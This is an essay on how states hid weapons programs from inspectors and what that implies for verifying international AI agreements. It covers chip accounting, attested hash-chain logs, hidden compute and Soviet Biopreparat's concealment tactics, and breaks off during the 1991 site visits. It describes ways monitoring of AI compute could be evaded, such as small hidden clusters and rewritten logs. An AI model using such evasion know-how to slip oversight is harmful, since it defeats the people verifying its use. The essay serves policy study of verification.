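# How States Hid Weapons Programs from Arms Inspectors, and What It Implies for Verifying AI Agreements

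## Arms inspections, undeclared programs and what an AI agreement would have to verify

Arms control verification means checking whether a state keeps its promise to limit or give up a weapon. It usually begins with the state declaring its relevant factories, laboratories, materials and stocks. Inspectors then visit the declared sites to count, take samples and question staff, while other governments watch from outside. Over the past half century, several states have run forbidden or undeclared weapons programs despite such agreements, some for many years. People who want international limits on AI have begun to study that record, because an AI agreement between rival powers would also have to deal with parties that sign and then cheat.

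No AI agreement with verification exists yet. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported in September that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted slower progress on the most capable models, and that Anthropic's Dario Amodei also wanted democracies to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that neither side explained how that would work. Inspectors can't verify a promise like that, so the parties would first have to turn it into claims that an outsider could check. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines that step for China and the United States.

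### Declared and undeclared sites

A declared site is a facility that a state has reported under an agreement and that inspectors may visit. An undeclared site is one that the state should have reported but did not. Verification therefore means checking both that declared sites are used as the state declared and that no undeclared sites exist.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) starts from a framework of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programs, and divides the tasks of checking declared sites and finding undeclared computing into two cases each. A site's declaration may be false, or it may accurately describe something the rules forbid, such as training an AI model on prohibited biological data. Undeclared computing can happen in the unreported hours of a cluster that inspectors know about, or in a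 cluster they don't know about.

Baker and colleagues reason that a verification system is about as good as its weakest part, because a state that wants to cheat will pick the route where inspectors are least likely to catch it. Suppose inspectors would catch 95% of violations at declared sites and 20% of those at undeclared ones. A well-informed cheat would build an undeclared site and face a 20% risk of being caught, however well inspectors monitor the declared ones. A cheat could also spread small violations over both routes so that neither looks serious. To guard against this, Baker and colleagues suggest a margin, such as halving the threshold that applies to each.

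The tasks overlap at some sites. A state may give a facility that does forbidden work a cover purpose, meaning a lawful activity offered as the reason for the facility. Inspectors then know where the facility is and may even have been inside, but they still don't know what it is for.

At declared sites, the basic tool is the material balance, a check that what a state made or imported equals what it used, destroyed and still holds:

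unaccounted for = (opening stock + production + imports) − (use + exports + destruction) − closing stock

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes how nuclear inspectors account for material. Each facility files a list of its nuclear material, with the type, quantity, location and form of every item, and the IAEA compares the list with what its inspectors measure. The difference is rarely exactly zero, since every measurement has some error, so somebody has to decide how large a gap matters. The method also covers only the material that is recorded. If a state acquired uranium secretly and kept it at an undeclared site, its declared accounts could still balance.

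To find undeclared sites, inspectors need information that the state did not choose to give them. One source is environmental sampling, which means collecting dust, soil or swabs to find traces of nuclear or other material. Another is national technical means, a state's own tools for watching others from outside, such as satellites and signals interception. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) notes that arms control treaties from SALT I in 1972 to New START in 2010 authorize these tools and forbid the parties to interfere with them.

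A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a suspected site at another party's request. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets any member demand one at any facility in any other member state, and the host may not refuse. According to Scher, no member has ever requested one, so there is no record of how well they work against a state that is hiding something.

### The rules in the four cases

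The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological agents and toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. Growing the same microbe in the same fermenter may therefore be legal or illegal, depending on whether the purpose is a vaccine or a weapon. The convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union held a veto, as Russia does now. Negotiators worked from 1995 to 2001 on a protocol that would have added inspections, but the effort collapsed when the United States rejected the draft.

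Iraq was under far harsher terms. In April 1991, Security Council resolution 687 set the conditions of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. It required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, and to declare what it had and where within 15 days. The Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which could inspect the sites Iraq declared and any others it chose. The IAEA handled the nuclear inspections, and economic sanctions stayed in place meanwhile. These terms were imposed on a defeated state, and it is hard to imagine a major power accepting anything similar in peacetime.

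The nuclear rules apply much more widely, because the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every member without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. These are inspections and accounts meant to show that no nuclear material has moved from civilian to military use. Traditional safeguards covered the material that a state declared. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, calls this a fundamental weakness, since the system was not designed to reliably detect what a state concealed.

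In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the model text of the Additional Protocol, which was meant to make undeclared nuclear programs easier to detect. The protocol extends states' declarations to the whole nuclear fuel cycle, gives inspectors access at short notice and allows environmental sampling at undeclared sites. But it binds only the states that bring it into force, and Iran signed it and never ratified it.

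Two of the cases involve a less famous rule, which requires a state to send the IAEA the design of any new nuclear facility. The original deadline was 180 days before nuclear material arrived there, so a state could build almost the whole plant without telling the agency. In 1992 the agency began asking states to report a new facility as soon as they decided to build it.

| State | Program | Rule broken or disputed | Years |
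|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Biopreparat, a network of biological weapons institutes and plants | The Biological Weapons Convention's ban on developing and producing such weapons | 1975–1992 |
| Iraq | Nuclear, chemical, biological and long-range missile programs | Resolution 687's demand that Iraq declare and give up these programs | 1991–1998 |
| Syria | Al-Kibar, a reactor able to produce plutonium | The duty to report a new nuclear facility to the IAEA; Syria denied that it was a reactor | About 2001–2007 |
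| Iran | Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant | The date by which Iran had to report the plant: on deciding to build it, or 180 days before nuclear material arrived | About 2006–2009 |

The Soviet dates begin when the convention took effect, although the program is older. The Iraqi dates are the years of UNSCOM's inspections. The Syrian and Iranian dates begin with construction, and both exact starts are uncertain.

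### What an AI agreement might limit

AI systems improve through more computing power, better algorithms and better data. Researchers measure the computing used to train a model in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt the most dangerous AI development. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares proposals and finds that others set the ban as high as 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times more.

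A limit on training alone would become less effective as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP would produce a model that takes 243 times as many operations (3^5) to train today. Their draft agreement therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, along with research that would make the monitoring easier to evade.

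AI research agents are doing more and more of that research. These systems plan and carry out research steps, such as writing code and running experiments, with little human direction. An agreement on automated research might forbid them to experiment with new training methods, require developers to register research plans in advance, or allow declared chips to run only approved models. Scher discusses measures of all these kinds and deliberately leaves open which research a treaty should ban.

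That gap will be hard to close because, as with the microbe in the fermenter, the same experiment can serve a lawful aim (such as making a model cheaper to run) or an unlawful one (such as making the next model more capable). Unless the parties agree on the boundary between the two before inspections start, inspectors could find everything and still have no agreed basis for calling it a violation.

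### Why chips, data centers and logs

A data center is a building that houses computers and the equipment to power and cool them. The data centers relevant to an AI agreement hold AI chips, the specialized processors that train and run large models. Because chips differ in speed, analysts measure computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, chips totaling 10,000 H100-equivalents draw about 10 megawatts of power, while chips totaling 100 fit in a 12-meter shipping container.

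The draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at a precision common in training, and a real training run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while 10,000 would need roughly three days. But 16 would reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks. The cap therefore protects well against large secret training runs but much less well against small secret experiments.

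Inspectors could keep accounts of something other than chips. Baker and colleagues considered electricity, algorithms and data, but electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms and data take up almost no physical space. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier verification study also favors tracking chips over tracking data centers, since many data centers train no AI and the chips come through a very narrow supply chain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML alone builds the most advanced lithography machines.

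This makes something like a material balance possible. Inspectors would compare the chips that left the factories with those installed at declared sites, in transit or scrapped. Any shortfall might be hidden compute, meaning AI chips held at undeclared sites or missing from the agreed count. Krawec proposes a hardware inventory modeled on the nuclear lists and rates its feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand one.

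Inspectors cannot tell what chips are doing by counting them. Most chips that run existing models can also train new ones, and an AI research agent running forbidden experiments may use the same hardware as one fixing bugs. Inspectors would therefore want an attested log, a record of what a computer did, signed by hardware or software so that later changes can be detected. *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026) defines this requirement precisely for AI agents. The parties first agree on a rule D that picks out the actions an agent must account for, such as running a tool, writing a file or starting another agent. Each such action must have a log entry that ties together the agent that acted, the action's inputs and outputs, and its place in the sequence. Neither the agent nor its operator can later alter or deny any of this without a checker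 noticing and locating the changed entry.

One way to build such a log is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and it changes if the data change at all. Each new fingerprint h_k is computed from the previous fingerprint and the new entry e_k:

h_k = H(h_{k−1}, e_k)

If an operator alters an old entry, every fingerprint after it will no longer match. The operator could still rewrite the entire chain, so inspectors have to receive the latest fingerprint regularly and store it where the operator can't reach it.

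The chain protects entries once someone has made them, but it cannot guarantee that they were true. Remote attestation helps with this. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that a sealed-off area of a processor can issue cryptographic proof that an agent is running specific, unmodified code, without the checker having to visit the machine. But Baker and colleagues expect determined attackers to be able to break current versions of these protections, and they think states may need to replace chips that are not secure enough.

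MIRI also suggests rerunning a sample of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust. AI agents' outputs can vary slightly between runs, so the parties would have to agree on how closely the results must match, and a wide margin would make some cheating easier to hide. They would also have to agree on rule D, on who holds the fingerprints, and on how inspectors can test a company's models without taking its secrets. None of these measures would produce a record from a chip that is missing from the count.

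## Three views of what the historical record implies for AI

How much those missing chips matter depends on how many a state could hide, for how long, and whether anyone would notice. People who have looked to the history of arms control for an answer hold three views. Some think a large covert AI effort would probably be found. Others think undeclared capacity is the weak point, as it was for nuclear inspectors in Iraq and Syria. Others doubt that past inspections are a good template for AI. These views overlap, and several people have argued for more than one.

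### A large covert effort would probably be found

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) makes the fullest historical case for this view. Baker, who later led the 2025 study of weakest links described above, wrote it mainly under contract for OpenAI's policy research team. He sorted nuclear agreements into three groups and examined how often verification had missed a serious violation. In treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the IAEA verifies compliance. In treaties limiting American and Soviet (later Russian) missiles, the two sides checked each other with satellites and, from 1987, inspectors. Test bans rely on sensors, including an international network of about 300 stations that detect sound waves and airborne particles from explosions.

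In each family, the strongest widely adopted verification system had no known major failure. The sensor network detected all six of North Korea's known tests. Under the three missile treaties with extensive inspections, the one accusation of serious secret cheating was the United States' charge that Russia had developed and flight-tested a banned missile. The accusation came 26 years after the treaty took effect, but Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate. No state is publicly known to have acquired its first nuclear weapons while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although by one count seven members tried.

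The weaker IAEA safeguards that preceded these systems were designed around declared sites, and they missed secret facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Yet Baker found no case in about fifty years of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a facility under those safeguards. Inspections may have deterred cheating where they applied and pushed it elsewhere.

"No known major failure" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Baker calls the Additional Protocol "nearly untested" against secret weapons work, because no state is known to have built a secret nuclear fuel plant while the protocol applied to it. The closest case is Iran, which applied the protocol for some years without having ratified it. Environmental samples from three suspected sites there contained man-made uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.

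Secrets that states kept successfully would not appear in the historical record. Baker expects few of these, partly because states want nuclear weapons for deterrence and prestige, which both depend on others knowing about the weapons. I would not rely on that reasoning for AI.

 A state could get much of the benefit of a powerful model, in espionage or weapons research for example, without telling anyone.

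Baker identifies which of the objections states raised to nuclear verification are likely to recur with AI, mainly fear of spying, cost and the lack of legal precedent. For each, Baker looks for a nuclear system that overcame an equal or worse version. On spying, the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, and under New START inspectors counted warheads through soft covers that hid the design. On cost, by a rough calculation, inspecting large AI data centers would take about as much money as states already accept spending on nuclear safeguards, or less. On precedent, the strongest systems all grew out of weaker ones, and the IAEA began with research reactors.

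Baker concludes with "qualified optimism", but the qualifications are substantial. Someone must first develop affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing its users' secrets. States must also set up an early, incomplete system whose powers they can expand quickly once there is political will. Even if both happen, the argument covers only training that takes thousands of specialized chips.

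*Verification for International AI Governance*, published in July 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion about rules on what data centers compute. It found that states cannot verify such rules today but could within a few years, given serious effort and political will. The paper deliberately assumed difficult conditions: developers can split training across many small data centers at little cost, algorithms may improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and a treaty might have to cover that work. Even assuming five years of effort, it found that detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons would remain largely unverifiable.

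Their scheme starts with a cryptographic commitment, a short string that fixes which data and code a machine used without revealing either. The operator later submits the real data and code to a neutral data center that both sides build and guard. Computers there check that the material matches the commitment, test it against the rules and release only the result. The commitments could come from security features already in some leading AI chips, or from new devices in the data center's network. Harack and colleagues think such devices might take only months of focused work, while new chip features would take years.

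All of that applies to declared computing. Harack and colleagues address hidden computing partly by counting chips, because the more chips a state accounts for, the smaller any secret project can be. Secret chip production would make the count unreliable, although money and engineers committed to declared factories are not available for secret ones.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, based *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) on this view. It is a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks the United States should do. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the reasoning in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Under the plan, the United States and China take joint control of new chips, trace the existing ones and move them all into data centers that the other side can audit. Each assumes that the other will cheat as much as it can. The group estimates that the two governments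 would find nearly all existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to become dangerous. In a summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox also write that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open projects.

The deal can work despite some cheating, but only for a while. Alexander concedes that once university-scale hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, deals between parties that don't trust each other become impossible. The plan is therefore to get what is needed from the agreement within a decade or two.

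### Undeclared capacity is the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten ask what happens to enforcement as the computing power needed for a violation shrinks. They divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips within the rules, keeping new chips inside the monitored system, and finding chips that are already outside it. At a monitored site, inspectors can have the power cut as a last resort, which works whatever the limit on computing power is. New chips come from a handful of factories, which governments could watch or, at worst, shut. Both jobs become more expensive as the limit falls, but they remain possible.

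Hidden chips become harder to find as sites shrink, because a smaller site gives off weaker signals and there are more ordinary buildings that look like it. This is why Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first. If algorithms improve threefold each year, the rate mentioned earlier, a task that now occupies 10,000 H100s would need about 120 of them in four years (10,000 ÷ 3^4). The hardware would then fit in little more than one shipping container instead of needing an industrial site.

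Koopmanschap and Barten warn that when inspectors can't find hidden sites, they monitor "only the compute that actors choose to show". Yet the eight proposals they compared focus more on chips already under monitoring than on finding hidden sites. But if governments tracked every new chip, inspectors would only have to search for those made before the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten also acknowledge that they know little about deliberate concealment, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than open research suggests.

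The historical record that made Baker an optimist also supports this worry. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq ran a secret nuclear program in buildings next to ones that the IAEA inspected, and the program was discovered only because Iraq lost the war. In Syria, the agency concluded that the building at al-Kibar had very likely been a reactor, but only several years after Israel had bombed it.

Baker collected experts' explanations for this gap in the older safeguards. Negotiators seem to have assumed that intelligence agencies would find and report secret plants, that most states couldn't build a complete fuel cycle alone, and that governments would never accept inspectors with far-reaching access. The first assumption proved false in Iraq, and the others stopped being true as technology spread and states got used to inspections. An AI agreement could easily repeat the mistake, for example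 by assuming that only giant data centers will ever matter.

A state can show what it has much more easily than it can show that something doesn't exist, and better inspection powers would not remove this difficulty. Harack and colleagues accept this. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared nuclear work was absent in 60 of the 132 states that had both comprehensive safeguards and the Additional Protocol.

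Scher, who co-wrote the Harack study, thinks AI research would be harder to detect than past weapons programs because it needs relatively few chips and little else that takes up space. An analysis Scher cites found that developers had needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two large language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The cap in the MIRI draft agreement is 16 H100-equivalents. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so the people running a secret program would eventually want a bigger cluster for testing. Scher also guesses that outlawing frontier research would cut the effort going into it to 1–10% of its earlier level. That is plausible for companies and researchers who fear prison, but much less so for a secret government project, because the same government would be responsible for prosecuting violations.

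A state might also hide the larger cluster. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), note that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce. A hidden site might therefore need no power from the public grid. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state could put its chips on the seabed, and whether heat, sound or cameras would reveal them. According to the paper, nobody yet knows whether underwater sites could work at the scale that frontier training requires.

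### Past inspections are a poor template

In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, published by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in June 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analyze 99 verification measures from 33 treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015. They conclude that historical inspection regimes will be insufficient for AI. An inspector who finds sarin, a nerve agent, has found a violation, because sarin has no civilian use. But a cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so the inspector has to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

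Hiring inspectors would also be difficult, because international inspectors earn roughly $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The rules would also become outdated quickly, because AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. By comparison, the 1997 inspection procedures for chemical weapons still largely work.

The sarin comparison makes older arms control look easier than it was, since biological weapons raise the same question of purpose. But biological weapons have no inspectorate either, so they offer little support for using older arms control as a template for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues still draw on the history. In their data, international inspectorates used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of states inspecting each other. Their proposed AI agreement would rely on continuous monitoring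 of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and would send inspectors when something looked wrong. Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, so that no government had to make the accusation.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an August article in the security magazine *War on the Rocks*, raises a more basic objection. It begins with the 1963 talks on banning all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government would tolerate, so no seismologist could have derived them.

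Daley applies this to a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size and open it to monitoring. To check a declaration, a monitor may want chip inventories, network traffic and records of use. Those records could also reveal how fast the monitored country can mobilize computing power, which sites do military work and how often a laboratory runs experiments. Better analysis increases this exposure, because a rival can store reports that look harmless now and study them later with more capable AI.

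The monitored state responds by releasing less information. That leaves more doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the agreement at home use the doubt to demand stricter proof. Stricter proof requires more access, which revives the fear of spying. Daley claims that a technically better monitor can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

Some evidence counts against this gloomy loop. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA report stating that there was no known substantiated case of the agency leaking a state's confidential safeguards information. But a missile factory has one purpose, while an AI data center may serve a hospital, a company's secret product and an intelligence agency on the same chips.

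Harack and colleagues believe that cryptography can prove compliance without revealing anything else. Daley wants this too and calls it "filterability", but regards it as conjecture when the adversary is a state. Even with a perfect protocol, Washington and Beijing would still have to decide how much remaining risk to accept. Daley also doubts that the two governments would want the same thing. Some Cold War agreements rested on both sides accepting rough parity, but a country that expects its lead in AI to become permanent has little reason to warn a rival of its progress.

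### Where the views part

The three views disagree on eight questions. The four historical cases can help answer some of them, while others depend on AI itself.

1. Can a civilian purpose hide a forbidden program? Harack and colleagues expect commitments and tests to show whether a declared data center is following the rules. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think somebody would still have to judge which capabilities are dangerous.

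2. Can inspectors with wide powers defeat active concealment? Baker credits broader powers with much of the improvement in nuclear safeguards. Daley expects demands for access to make the inspected state more guarded.

3. Does finding one secret site reveal the rest? Plan A relies on sales records to trace chips wherever they went. If a state splits its hidden compute among small, separate sites, exposing one may do little to expose the next.

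4. Does anyone find a secret site before it starts work? Plan A allows more than a decade before a covert project becomes dangerous. Daley points out that finding a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model is too late to serve as a warning.

5. How long did concealment last, and what ended it? Baker considers tips from national intelligence agencies irreplaceable for finding undeclared sites, while Andersson Sundén and colleagues would make continuous monitoring the main layer.

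6. Are data centers easier to find than weapons plants? Alexander stresses that most AI chips sit in enormous, power-hungry buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten reply, in effect, that a violation may not need such a building for long.

7. Do AI research agents leave inspectors fewer witnesses or more records? Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers, but also that intensive monitoring of them raises fewer legal and moral objections.

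8. Would states share secret evidence and act on it? Harack and colleagues warn that a government may keep quiet about a violation to protect the source that revealed it. Detection would then do little for the other parties to the agreement.

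## Can a civilian purpose hide a forbidden program? The Soviet Biopreparat network

The Soviet Union did much of its forbidden biological weapons work inside Biopreparat, an organization that also made medicines, veterinary products and pesticides. In January 1991, British and American specialists visited four of its institutes and left convinced that they had seen a weapons program. They couldn't prove it, because almost everything they saw could also have had a lawful use.

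### A weapons program in a civilian industry

By the late 1960s Soviet biology lagged far behind the West's, largely because Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist allied with the secret police, had suppressed genetics for decades. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money for the new techniques of genetic engineering. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) argues that he got it by promoting the techniques as a source of weapons. In one story, possibly apocryphal, he said the Central Committee would never pay for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon.

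A top-secret Soviet edict of 1971 gave military biotechnology high priority and ordered the creation of Biopreparat. The government set it up in 1973, a year after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1974 a second edict promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry, which gave new laboratories and fermenters a civilian explanation.

Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, estimates that the whole Soviet program employed about 65,000 people at 40 to 50 facilities. Just under 40 of those facilities belonged to Biopreparat, and about 30,000 of its staff worked on weapons. It officially answered to a civilian ministry for the medical and microbiological industries, but the Ministry of Defense's 15th Directorate, which ran the military side of the program, funded Biopreparat, supplied most of its staff and supervised its work.

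Biopreparat's institutes divided the research among themselves. Obolensk, south of Moscow, worked on bacteria such as plague and anthrax. Vector, at Koltsovo in Siberia, worked on viruses, including smallpox. The Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad studied how to process the agents, for instance by milling them into fine particles. The network also ran plants that could produce agents in bulk, including Omutninsk in western Russia and Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

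### How the cover worked

*Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) describes the plant at Omutninsk, where Ken Alibek, then a young army doctor, started work in 1975. Officially the plant made pesticides and other farm chemicals, and on most days a visitor to the production hall would have seen it making pesticides. The production workers didn't know that it was also kept ready to make biological weapons in wartime. Military trainees practiced there by growing a bacterium that kills insects but is harmless to people, using the same methods that would later serve for weapons.

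Many Biopreparat plants sold veterinary and pharmaceutical products at home and abroad, and roughly 15% of the institutes' work was civilian.

Some equipment made no sense in a pesticide factory, so Biopreparat told people who saw more a different story, that the work was for defense. Because the convention allows protective research, a laboratory could keep plague bacteria, infect animals with them and study how the bacteria spread through the air, while its director claimed to be developing vaccines.

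The same stories also deceived the staff. According to Smithson, most new scientists accepted jobs studying how a virus or bacterium causes disease. Those who received a higher clearance were told that their results would help defend the country against a secret American weapons program. Scientists learned that the work was offensive only at the next level, and they learned about particular weapons only at the level above that. At Vector, about 30 of 4,200 employees held the special clearance for the offensive program.

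Managers also told scientists not to discuss their work with people in neighboring laboratories. Institutes used post office box numbers as addresses. Alibek never wore his uniform and carried two identity documents, one showing his military rank and one describing him as a civilian employee. A general controlled the program's budget, which the government considered too secret for the civilian planners who ran the rest of the economy. Zilinskas points out that American researchers interviewed senior Soviet military planners in the early 1990s, and the word "biological" never appears in the two volumes of results.

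Many employees guessed the truth anyway. They noticed unusual security around nearby buildings and found it odd that they were forbidden to discuss their work. But they had only suspicions, not proof. The KGB watched them constantly, and anyone who wanted to report a suspicion had no free press or independent court to go to. So although tens of thousands of people worked in the program, for years no high-level insider reached the West.

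The Ministry of Defense ran its own institutes separately from Biopreparat, so even a complete inspection of Biopreparat would have missed the military part of the program. The main institutes were at Kirov, at Zagorsk near Moscow and at Sverdlovsk in the Urals, and the army tested weapons on an island in the Aral Sea. Biopreparat supplied these sites with expertise and gave the wider program a respectable front.

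No inspections of any kind took place before 1991. Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky (1991), in *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*, explain that the United States had already decided to give up its own biological weapons and didn't want the delay of negotiating checks on others. The Soviet Union generally preferred each state to rely on its own intelligence. Sweden and some other countries asked for stronger verification but didn't get it.

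From 1987, members of the convention exchanged yearly declarations about laboratories built to contain dangerous microbes. The Soviet Union named eight centers with the highest level of containment, all of them civilian, and four military ones at the next level down. It also listed a military epidemiology unit at Sverdlovsk that the rules didn't require it to mention. The forms asked for each laboratory's location, funding, size and field of work. A government could fill in most of that accurately and still lie about the purpose. Soviet declarations in those years described a purely defensive program.

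### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979 workers at Compound 19, an army plant in Sverdlovsk that made dried anthrax, failed to replace a ventilation filter. Smithson estimates that about 100 grams of anthrax escaped. Dozens of people downwind died.

Officials told residents that the victims had eaten contaminated meat from the black market. Alibek and Handelman, relying on what army colleagues later told Alibek, write that the authorities supported this story by printing leaflets warning against unofficial food sellers, jailing several of the sellers and killing more than a hundred stray dogs. In their account, KGB officers posing as doctors visited the victims' families with false death certificates, while others destroyed hospital records. An American physicist who was in the city on an exchange program noticed nothing unusual.

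The story was plausible because anthrax is a disease of cattle and sheep, and people catch it from infected animals. But eating infected meat affects the gut, and many of these patients had anthrax of the lungs. Some were factory workers who had no contact with animals. By March 1980, the US Defense Intelligence Agency had accounts from four Soviet sources. The most important source was a physician who had spoken with doctors treating the patients. His or her description didn't fit infection through meat or through the skin.

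Conclusive evidence came only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1994 Matthew Meselson, an American biologist, and a team of American and Russian researchers published a map of where the victims had lived and worked. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running from the compound to the southern edge of the city. The strip matched the wind direction on a day shortly before the first people fell ill, and livestock had died in villages farther along the same line. Contaminated meat would have made people ill wherever they bought it, rather than mainly downwind of the compound.

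So American intelligence had a largely correct explanation within a year, but the program continued for more than a decade. One reason is that the outbreak implicated only a single army compound, and nothing about it revealed that dozens of civilian institutes belonged to the same effort. The Carter and Reagan administrations raised the matter with Moscow several times, but Soviet diplomats replied that such accusations were damaging the convention. In the late 1980s, Soviet health officials were still telling foreign audiences that contaminated meat had caused the outbreak, and no inspector could go to Sverdlovsk to check.

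American analysts also disagreed about how much the evidence showed. Reports in the 1980s identified at least seven military sites and described suspicions that Soviet scientists were engineering new pathogens. Doug MacEachin, the CIA's head of arms control, thought those reports had gone beyond the evidence too often to be credible. Some details were wrong. For example, a 1986 Defense Intelligence Agency booklet attributed the outbreak to an explosion that released 10 kilograms of anthrax, a hundred times Smithson's figure. Many officials in London and Washington also assumed that a country with nuclear weapons wouldn't bother with biological ones.

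Overhead photographs couldn't settle the argument. Those taken in 1957 had shown a guarded military site on the Aral Sea island, but as late as 1986 American analysts called it only a "candidate" for biological weapons testing. At Stepnogorsk, the bunkers were recognizable from above, but the main buildings gave no sign of the huge weapons factory inside.

Suspicion of the military site at Sverdlovsk pushed anthrax production further behind civilian cover. In 1981 Leonid Brezhnev ordered the weapons-making equipment moved from Sverdlovsk to Stepnogorsk, which Biopreparat ran. Alibek and Handelman write that Biopreparat had argued for a larger role on the grounds that its civilian appearance made the West less likely to suspect it. Alibek soon became director at Stepnogorsk.

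### What Pasechnik added

Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of the Leningrad institute, defected to Britain in 1989, in October by most accounts, though Zilinskas gives March. Britain and the United States already had a lot of intelligence on Soviet biology, but it was in fragments that skeptics could explain away one at a time. Pasechnik could tell them what the institutes were for and how large the effort was, and he had directed much of the work he described.

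His information was credible enough to reach Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush, whose governments confronted the Soviet leadership in private. Mikhail Gorbachev denied having a weapons program, then invited British and American experts to visit Biopreparat. According to Smithson, the Politburo had approved a plan to let them see only sites that staff had carefully cleaned. In a separate document, Gorbachev stipulated that weapons development and production should resume afterwards.

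Pasechnik knew his own institute and several others in detail, but he knew much less about the program as a whole, and the military institutes remained closed.

### The visits of January 1991

The two sides first had to negotiate how long each visit would last, how many people could come, what they could record, which vaccinations they needed and where each site began and ended. These were reasonable things to settle, but negotiating them gave the Soviets months to prepare. The visitors wanted to see institutes that Pasechnik had described in detail. By Alibek's account, the Ministry of Defense refused to open any military site, and he had to decide which parts of Biopreparat to "sacrifice". He left out Stepnogorsk and Omutninsk because their large fermenters would have clearly revealed a weapons program.

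Staff at the four chosen institutes removed what they could, disinfected laboratories and learned prepared answers. Alibek, by then Biopreparat's first deputy chief, hosted the 15 visitors. They had two days at each institute, and Alibek and Handelman describe a deliberate effort to waste that time. The bus driver had orders not to hurry, directors gave long speeches, and the hosts served large lunches with plenty of vodka and cognac.

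At Obolensk, the director warned the visitors that anyone who entered certain laboratories might have to spend two weeks in quarantine. The rule was real but unnecessary then, because staff had just disinfected the whole site. The warning still helped keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the chambers for testing aerosols, clouds of fine particles that people can inhale.

Chris Davis, who led the British group, had brought a map and asked to see a particular large building. The building held a chamber for setting off small explosives and measuring how well microbes survived. A scientist claimed to have lost the key to one room, then said the light bulb had failed, and tried to grab Davis's flashlight. When Davis lit the walls, he saw the pits that flying fragments leave. The scientist said workmen had made them with hammers while trying to make a badly built door fit.

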